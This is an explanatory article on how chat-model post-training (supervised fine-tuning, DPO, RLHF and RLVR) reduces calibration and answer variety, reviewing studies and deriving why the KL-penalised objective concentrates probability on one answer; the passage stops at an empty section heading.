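# Preserving Uncertainty in Language Models Trained with Human Feedback

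## What uncertainty means in a chat model and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its replies. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. The method became famous through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chat models.

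Before it is trained with human feedback, a language model often spreads its probability over several answers to a question, but afterwards it tends to give a single answer confidently. To determine whether training must have this effect, we first have to specify which kind of uncertainty is lost, because the word covers several properties of a model, and one can change without the others.

### One question, a hundred replies

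Take the question "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", an example from Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* Put it to a chat model a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, and suppose that 60 replies name Arthur Meighen and 40 name Robert Borden. (The numbers are invented, but the model in their example did waver between these two names.) The shares 0.6 and 0.4 are the model's answer distribution for this question. Nan and colleagues sum up such a distribution by its Shannon entropy,

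$$U(Q) = -\sum_k P(v_k)\log P(v_k),$$

where $P(v_k)$ is the share of samples that give the answer $v_k$. Entropy is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they spread out. The 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two answers.

Uncertainty can also show in the token probabilities. A model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it names the prime minister straight away, it gives "Arthur" a probability of about 0.6, and drawing a hundred samples is a slow way to estimate that number. If it reasons first, it settles on Meighen in one sample and Borden in another, and by the time it writes the name, it may give that name a probability near 1. The uncertainty would then show up in repeated sampling but not in the final tokens of a single reply.

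The third place is the reply itself, where the model can state its confidence. Researchers ask for a number or for a phrase from a fixed scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a scale of ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%. The model generates its stated confidence as it does any other text, so it need not agree with the answer distribution or the token probabilities.

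Some measures combine asking the model about its confidence with reading its token probabilities. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses P(True), in which the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability that the next token is "True". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses token probabilities to refine the model's stated confidence. It averages the ten digits that could follow the decimal point, weighted by their probabilities. A model that is likely to state either 0.6 or 0.9 therefore gets a value in between, whereas ordinary sampling would return one or the other.

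### Three sources of doubt

The split over the Canadian prime minister may come from an underspecified question rather than from ignorance. Borden held the office until July 1920 and Meighen took over that month, so both answers fit the question as worded.

Nan and colleagues compare it with a school science question about which sequence of energy transformations follows when someone turns on a battery-operated flashlight. Ten samples split evenly between "electrical to chemical to light" and "chemical to electrical to light". Only the second is right, because a battery stores chemical energy. In this case, the model lacks a fact or fails to use it.

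Uncertainty also arises because informed people disagree, and neither a clearer question nor a better-informed model would remove this uncertainty. For example, readers may all fully understand an online comment and still disagree about whether its writer is annoyed or angry.

The entropy of the answers does not distinguish these cases, because a 60–40 split has the same entropy whatever produced it. Nan and colleagues tried to separate the first two. They used a second model to label the cause of the disagreement among ten sampled answers per question, then rewrote each question to remove the ambiguity and sampled again. Entropy fell sharply for questions labelled "ambiguity" but hardly moved for those labelled "knowledge gap". This is decent evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty differ in the model's behaviour as well as in theory, although the tests used older models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct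 and GPT-3.5-turbo), which the researchers chose because they were so often unsure.

The standard for genuine doubt depends on the source of the doubt. When the model may not know a fact, its confidence should match its accuracy, so half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence should be right. When the question is underspecified, the doubt should reflect the plausible readings and disappear once the asker picks one. The best reply to the Canadian question names both men with their dates and states each with certainty. "Meighen, 60% sure" would be a poor reply even if such answers were right 60% of the time, because it presents an ambiguity in the question as a lack of knowledge.

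When people disagree about an answer, a model's uncertainty should match the spread of opinion, but this can conflict with matching its confidence to its accuracy. Suppose six in ten readers think a comment expresses annoyance and the other four think it expresses anger. A model that matches this split gives 60% to annoyance and 40% to anger. If the test keeps only the majority label, "annoyance" counts as correct every time, and the model looks underconfident by 40 percentage points.

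Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, observed this conflict in classifiers trained on Reddit comments. Three to five annotators had sorted each comment into 28 emotions. The method that came closest to the annotators' own distribution was at a distance of 0.490, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The alternatives were between 0.516 and 0.538. But measured against the majority label, the same method had an average gap of 0.193 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.061 for the most basic classifier. Rescaling the probabilities after training moved the two measures in opposite directions. These were small classifiers, not chat models, and a distance of 0.490 is still far from the annotators' distribution. Soft labels, which record the share of annotators behind each option,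 did little by themselves, since the best method scored 0.492 with majority labels.

### How training with human feedback works

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps, starting from a model that has learned only to continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training, gives only his name and his dates in office.

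In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers in the form of a chat assistant. In the second, annotators compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

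$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%; a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters.

The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi$ over replies) writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to raise

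$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this step. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The policy that solves this trade-off has a known form, and much of the argument about lost variety depends on that form.

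Chat models now usually also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. For a maths problem, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, and RLVR as a way to raise performance where answers can be checked. A reward for correctness alone "provides no incentive for calibrated confidence" (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026, *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*) and can encourage overconfident guessing, because a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance both earn 0. Some RLVR recipes, including the one in that paper, also set $\beta$ to zero. RLHF is therefore only one possible cause of overconfidence in a finished chat model.

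### Saying "yes" and believing "yes"

For a model trained only to predict text, the probability of saying "yes" is a fair approximation of the probability it assigns to "yes" being true. Training penalises the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows in the text. On factual questions, those frequencies are often close to the probability that the answer is correct.

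After RLHF, the same number instead describes which reply the model will choose, given that some replies earn a higher score than others. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the answer to a question is yes, can say only "yes" or "no", and earns 1 point for a right answer. Always saying "yes" earns her 0.8 points on average. Saying "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, to match her belief, earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. She should always say "yes", which is also better for the people who consult her, because they always get the more likely answer. But an observer who treated how often she says "yes" as her degree of belief would record 100% and wrongly conclude that she was overconfident.

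A narrow answer distribution on a yes-or-no question is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost information about its own limits. The better test is whether the model still reports a probability of 80% when it can answer in more than one word.

The argument applies only to questions with one right answer and replies with room for only one. It doesn't justify always writing the same poem when asked for a poem, or giving only one side of a question on which informed people disagree. Even for yes-or-no questions, RLHF removes a useful measure of uncertainty. Earlier training rewarded accurate token probabilities directly, so getting them took no extra work. After RLHF, a user has to rely on the confidence the model states, and the model is rewarded for stating it accurately only to the extent that the reward model can tell a well-judged 80% from a badly judged one.

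### Scoring confidence

A source of confidence values is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in it:

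$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Zero is best. The value depends somewhat on where one draws the bins.

The Brier score is computed without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $c$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is also better here.

Neither directly measures discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

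Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The scores then depend on what it says about its confidence:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on sixty answers (54 right), 15% on the other forty (6 right) | 0 | 0.105 | 0.875 |

Moving from the first row to the second removes the calibration error, but it doesn't help a user identify which 40 answers to distrust, because every answer still has the same confidence score. Only the third row helps with that, and its ECE is the same as the second row's.

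The Brier score reflects the difference because it combines both qualities. It equals calibration error plus the difficulty of the questions, minus what forecasters call resolution, which is how well the stated values separate right answers from wrong ones. In the table, difficulty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 throughout. The first row adds a calibration error of 0.09, and the third subtracts a resolution of 0.135. *are language models good at making predictions*, a forum post on GPT-4's forecasts, used this breakdown to check whether the model was worse at science than at politics or had just been given harder science questions. It concluded that GPT-4 was in fact better at predicting politics.

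The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Take the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome, without the square. With $p = 0.6$, an honest 60% costs 0.48 on average and a claim of complete certainty costs 0.40, so the rule pays the forecaster to exaggerate. The logarithmic penalty used in text prediction is proper. A reward for correctness alone takes no account of $q$ at all, which is why some researchers add a scoring rule to the reward.

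### When the measures disagree

Nan and colleagues compared stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among samples on two sets of maths problems and one set of factual questions, and agreement won on every measure. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school maths its AUROC was 0.891, against 0.636 for stated confidence. For GPT-4o on the factual questions its ECE was 0.140, against 0.455. (On the harder maths set their results list exactly the same three figures for the stated confidence of both models. That looks like a copying slip, and those figures are best left out of account.)

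*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. On 100 trivia questions, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another, while agreement with three further samples reached 0.765 and 0.790. Part of the reason may be that three samples allow only four levels of agreement, which leaves many ties. Trivia also differs from maths, where separate attempts at a solution can go wrong in different ways. One model gave only nine wrong answers and the other eight, so the exact figures are imprecise. But all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer in four of the nine cases and two of the eight. A model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it, and its answer distribution will show no uncertainty because the model has none.

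Stated confidence is less reliable in smaller models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities on the same items. In the worst cases, the model stated high confidence even though its first-token probabilities were widely spread, so its wording did not reflect its internal uncertainty.

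The comparison between stated confidence and token probability also depends on the prompt used to measure token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. They tested five open models on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings. After the bare question, the answers' average token probability was 0.149, with an AUROC of 0.568. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average was 0.732, with an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, higher than token probability after the bare question but lower than after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 settings, changing the prompt also changed which signal had the better ECE. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about which signal deserves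 more trust, and differences in prompts could partly explain why.

This matters for claims about how RLHF affects calibration, which usually rest on comparing a model's token probabilities before and after training. Kim and Kang repeated their test on the base versions of the same five models and found a weaker effect. The shift in ECE was statistically clear in 11 settings, compared with 19 for the chat versions. Using a single prompt to compare a model before and after training can therefore make greater sensitivity to the prompt look like a loss of calibration.

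## How much uncertainty training removes, and at which stage

Post-training is everything that follows a model's initial training on text. The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model assigned to each option with how often options given that probability were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards.

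Both ECE values are low partly because OpenAI counted all four options for each question, and a capable model can safely give the three wrong ones a probability near zero. The values are therefore not comparable with an ECE computed for the chosen answer alone. The plots show GPT-4 only before and after post-training, so they are good evidence that something in post-training damaged its calibration but weak evidence that RLHF did.

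### Calibration, stage by stage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested the stages separately on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the data made it worse still. Examples generated by an OpenAI model worsened calibration more than examples written by volunteers, perhaps because the generated ones were more alike. The researchers then ran RLHF for three passes over the data on the model tuned with the generated examples, and its ECE did not get significantly worse.

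Two features of the experiment weaken this result. GPT-4 ranked the replies for the reward model, so no human preferences were involved. The researchers also saved computing power by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their supervised runs, LoRA kept the damage to calibration slight, often around 0.001 as training went on, so it may also have limited the damage from RLHF. The experiment does show that a light round of RLHF need not add much to the damage supervised fine-tuning has already done.

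*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. From the base to the tuned version, expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. It was between 0.371 and 0.400 for the other three tuned models.

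Some of that rise in calibration error may come from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. In the main results, tuning lowered the accuracy of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 57.7% to 47.6%. If the tuned model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 74%, up from about 58%, and the lower accuracy would explain 10 of the 26 points of calibration error. But in a second table, which splits the results by question set, accuracy rises after tuning for the other four models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B. That table also gives ECE values of 0.388 and 0.338 for the tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, which are hard to reconcile with an overall value of 0.262. Both tables show calibration getting much worse after tuning, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

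The paper reports that tuned models make 10 to 35 times as many errors with a confidence of at least 95%. This exaggerates the loss of calibration, because tuned models also give more correct answers at that confidence. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, confident errors rose from 38 to 596, about sixteenfold, while confident correct answers rose from 1,406 to 4,996. The error rate among confident answers therefore rose about fourfold, from 2.6% to 10.7%. The tuned model is still clearly overconfident, since a calibrated model would get at most 5% of these answers wrong.

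The wording of the prompt matters here too, as Kim and Kang's experiments suggest it would. Huang and colleagues gave three of the tuned models the questions with and without the usual chat formatting. Removing the formatting eliminated 85% of the extra confident errors in LLaMA-3-8B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 49% in Mistral-7B. Their conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the extra errors therefore fits only Mistral-7B. But even without the formatting, the models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so the formatting is only part of the explanation.

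Comparing released pairs cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning, because an instruction-tuned model has usually been through several training stages before release. Huang and colleagues therefore also followed two open models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Both models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common substitute for RLHF. DPO has the same objective, including the KL penalty, but fits the policy to pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

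The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 gives a cleaner comparison because its answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage. It made 63 confident errors as a base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. Confident correct answers also increased, so the error rate among confident answers is again more informative. Calculated from the paper's figures, that rate rose from 4.2% to 8.0%, 11.6% and then 13.5%. Calibration among confident answers worsened at every stage, by nearly as much after DPO as after supervised fine-tuning.

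The results for the other model, Zephyr, are harder to interpret. Its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is an artefact of length. After supervised fine-tuning the model answered in whole sentences, which can be phrased in many ways, and this pulled the average token probability below 95%. Huang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by measuring the entropy of the first token, which fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. But replies ran to 30 or 40 tokens after DPO, and the first token of a reply that long is often just the start of a stock phrase. Some of the fall in entropy therefore probably reflects more uniform phrasing rather than greater certainty about the answer.

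Preference training can also damage calibration by itself if it goes on long enough. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO on an already tuned Mistral-7B, ECE rose from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.324 after the third and 0.410 after the tenth. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points over the same period, which explains part of the rise, and ten epochs is far more than usual.

All of these studies measure confidence by token probabilities, and none tests whether the tuned models would also overstate their confidence when asked how confident they are.

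### Variety, stage by stage

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models that had also been through RLHF with a learned reward model. RLHF made the replies to a given prompt much less varied, although the models handled unfamiliar inputs better. This is direct evidence that RLHF itself removes variety, but because the comparison starts from the supervised model, it doesn't show how much variety had already been lost.

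Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the base model instead. They used Olmo 3 7B, whose developers release the training data and a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) after each stage. They drew 16 replies per prompt from 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. To measure semantic diversity, they converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the distances between the vectors.

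Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The researchers removed the reasoning before measuring, so the figures describe only the final answers. In Think, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity, DPO removed another 4 percentage points, and RLVR restored 4. In Instruct, supervised fine-tuning removed 38%, DPO another 23 points, and RLVR another 5. The two versions ended up with similarly little diversity, Think with 38% of the base model's and Instruct with 34%.

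Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think learned from reasoning written by only two other models, whereas Instruct's examples came from a broader set of sources. This is plausible, but Instruct was also trained from the version of Think that had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model, and this second round of supervised fine-tuning restored some of the variety. So supervised fine-tuning can widen the range of answers as well as narrow it, at least when it follows a round that narrowed it severely.

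A third group of Olmo models went straight from the base model to RLVR, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make answers uniform, though these models may have kept their variety because training hardly changed them. They got 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

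Supervised fine-tuning can remove much of a model's uncertainty without any preference training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models write stories and used another model to label features such as the location, the genre and the main character's name. When they fine-tuned models themselves, using only supervised examples, the stories became less varied as the number of examples increased and as the models fit them more closely. They also compared released base and instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. That comparison has the usual weakness of released pairs, but it is a reason not to assume that the problem is confined to small models.

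### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

When a model stops giving wrong answers, its answers become less varied, but that loss is harmless. To measure how much of the lost diversity came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all replies with that of correct replies on six tasks with checkable answers. If training had only removed errors, the correct replies would be as varied as before training.

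The share of the lost variety that remained among correct replies depended heavily on the task. It was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% in maths, and 38% and less than 10% on the two programming tests. Most of the variety lost in code was therefore among wrong programs. Stories and contested questions can't be split this way because they have no set of correct answers to compare.

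How much variety training appears to remove depends as much on the measure as on the task. On story prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the model was telling much the same story in many different words. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity, yet a classifier still found that its replies contradicted each other more often than they agreed. This was no longer true of Instruct's replies. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of views or incoherence, and neither measure shows whether the remaining views match those that people hold.

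Narrower answers also make it harder to detect mistakes by asking the same question again. On grade-school maths, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24% but Think's by only 0.4%, because Think's answers nearly always agreed. Huang and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples was almost useless for spotting errors among answers with at least 95% confidence, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Their test was hard by design, because such confident answers rarely vary. Nan and colleagues did not select answers by confidence, and agreement worked well for spotting errors in the tuned model they tested on similar maths problems.

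### Default answers and requested answers

A model that always gives the same answer may still be able to give another when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training models towards one side of a disagreement. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They trained on about half of the questions, then used the rest to measure which side the models took by default and whether they could take either side when told to.

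After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on 100% of the test questions, up from an average of 50%. The share of questions on which it could follow instructions to take either side fell from 88% to 0.9%, and its success at recognising which answer expressed which value fell from 76% to 11%.

The loss looks far smaller when the model writes its own answer. When the model was told to take the untrained side, its replies fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. It could still argue for the option it almost never picked in the multiple-choice test. That test records only which option is more probable, so a moderate shift in probability can change nearly every answer, while in free text the same shift produces a weaker argument.

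With RLHF, the model chose the trained side more often when the KL penalty was weaker. It did so on 52% of the questions when the penalty's weight $\beta$ was 0.2, on 69% at 0.05, on 90% at 0.02 and on 92% at 0.001. (Dierking and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight.) Multiple-choice steerability, the ability to follow instructions to take either side, fell during training at every setting and fell faster with a weaker penalty. In free text, the default again moved further as the penalty weakened, but steerability did not follow the same pattern. The multiple-choice figures for RLHF need some caution because the trained models often gave the two answer letters less than half of their probability combined, and the test compares only that share.

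The preferences in these runs were simulated and unanimous, so the numbers do not estimate what RLHF does to an ordinary chat model. A model that learned to take one side by default was doing what its developers trained it to do. The loss of steerability is more worrying, because the models were not trained to ignore instructions. In the supervised models, a small number of updates on recognising the two sides reversed this loss, bringing both recognition and steerability above 90% while leaving the default largely unchanged. The similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts may have helped, but the models had evidently retained the other point of view.

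### The share that belongs to RLHF

For the two studies with stage-by-stage figures, the table gives each stage's approximate share of the net loss from the base model to the final one, calculated from the published values. A negative share means the stage reversed some of the loss.

| Measure and model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity, Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 6% | −6% |
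| Semantic diversity, Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| First-token entropy, Tülu 3 (Huang and colleagues) | 48% | 40% | 13% |
| Error rate among confident answers, Tülu 3 (Huang and colleagues) | 42% | 38% | 20% |

On these measures, preference training accounts for between 6% and 40% of the loss, and supervised fine-tuning accounts for more in every row. But none of these models went through RLHF with a separate reward model. DPO, the closest method here, has the same objective but learns from a fixed set of reply pairs, while RLHF learns from replies the policy writes as it trains. For RLHF, Kirk and colleagues found a clear loss of variety, and Zhu and colleagues found almost no further loss of calibration. Neither result shows what share of the total loss of variety comes from RLHF, so this evidence doesn't support a single percentage for it.

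The share of the diversity loss attributed to each stage also depends on the order of the stages. DPO removed 4 points of diversity from Think and 23 from Instruct, but Think had only 38 points left before DPO, while Instruct had 62. DPO therefore removed about 11% of Think's remaining diversity and 37% of Instruct's, which is still a large difference, though smaller than the raw figures suggest. If a developer could run DPO first, DPO would probably account for a larger share of the loss, and supervised fine-tuning for a smaller one, even if the final model were the same.

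These differences explain much of the apparent disagreement between the studies. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduces variety in a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues found that their models lost most of their variety earlier in training. Zhu and colleagues found that a light form of training had little effect on calibration, which is a different property from variety. The remaining conflict is between this result and the Tülu 3 figures, in which calibration clearly worsened after preference training. The two differ in method, in the number of weights trained and in the questions asked, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

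No published study appears to have isolated the stage at which training removes uncertainty in the leading commercial models of 2026. The closest of these studies is Dierking and colleagues' work on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model. They could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's own service, starting from the version already released. Measuring the effect of each stage would require access to the model before and after that stage, which the developers of the leading models do not give to the public.

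## Why the training objective concentrates on one answer

Preference training reduced variety in most of the models whose training stages researchers have compared, partly because of the objective that RLHF and DPO share. A short calculation gives the policy that maximises this objective. If that policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer, longer training and better optimisation bring the model closer to giving that answer almost every time.

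### The best policy under a KL penalty

Written out for a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where the sums run over all possible replies. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a compact proof of which policy maximises it. The proof starts from a reweighted version of the reference model,

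$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\,[\log p_\beta(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \log Z]$. Put that into the objective, and the reference terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = p_\beta$. The best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

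*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, there is no prior and the objective is just the expected reward. Any probability on a lower-scoring reply lowers it, so the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring reply, or on several if they tie.

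Korbak and colleagues point out that the model would collapse onto one answer even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and the optimiser tried every possible reply. They concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one, but a model that keeps a full distribution also lets users measure its uncertainty. They argue that the KL penalty solves the problem by turning reward maximisation into Bayesian updating of the original model, and that this explains why RLHF preserves the original model's fluency and diversity.

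How much diversity survives an update depends on how strong the evidence is, however, and here the strength of the evidence depends on $\beta$.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose that annotators compare two answers, A and B, and 60% prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between their scores must then be $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. Suppose also that the reward model learns this gap exactly and that the reference model gives each answer 50%. In the best policy, the ratio of the two probabilities is

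$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ the ratio is 1.5, and the policy reproduces the annotators' 60–40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the policy gives A 98% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy gives the majority answer for other splits, starting from a 50–50 reference.

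| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 75–25 | 75% | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In each of these cases, the reward model correctly represented the annotators' disagreement as a small gap in score, and the policy step then magnified the gap. In Bayesian terms, setting $\beta = 0.1$ means counting the same evidence ten times, as if ten independent findings had each favoured A by three to two.

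The penalty is too small to prevent the model from concentrating on one answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, moving from 50–50 to 98–2 raises the expected reward by 0.196 and adds a penalty of 0.061. Dropping B altogether would raise the penalty only to $\beta \ln 2$, or 0.069. In general, putting all the probability on one reply $y$ adds a penalty of $-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is small for any reply that was reasonably likely to begin with.

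Setting $\beta = 1$ reproduces the annotators' split in this example only because the reference model has no preference. If the reference model has learned from its training text that 60% of people favour A, then $\beta = 1$ gives 69–31, because the same opinion counts twice. Keeping the split at 60–40 would then require an infinitely strong penalty. No single value of $\beta$ therefore reproduces the annotators' split on every question.

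The best policy depends on the rewards and $\beta$ only through their ratio, so doubling every reward and doubling $\beta$ leaves it unchanged. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little unless one also knows how widely the rewards are spread. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) takes $\beta = 0.001$ as a commonly used value. At that value, if two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other under the best policy.

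Such ratios describe where training leads if it runs to the end, but a real run may stop long before that. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain how reward grows during training. In one well-known set of RLHF experiments, it rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula is therefore better evidence of which way training pushes a model than of where a given model will end up. That direction matches the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, whose models took the trained side more often as the penalty weakened.

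The formula also applies to whole replies, so an answer's share is the total share of all the replies that give it. Training amplifies a reward gap that comes from wording as much as an equal gap that comes from content. If annotators prefer a certain turn of phrase in 55% of otherwise equal comparisons, a policy that started at 50–50 will use it 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A reply that presents both A and B and mentions that people disagree is scored like any other. If annotators like it best, training concentrates on that reply, and repeated samples look alike even though each one expresses doubt. The objective removes variation between samples, but whether the text still expresses doubt depends on which replies earn the highest reward.

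### When acceptable answers earn the same reward

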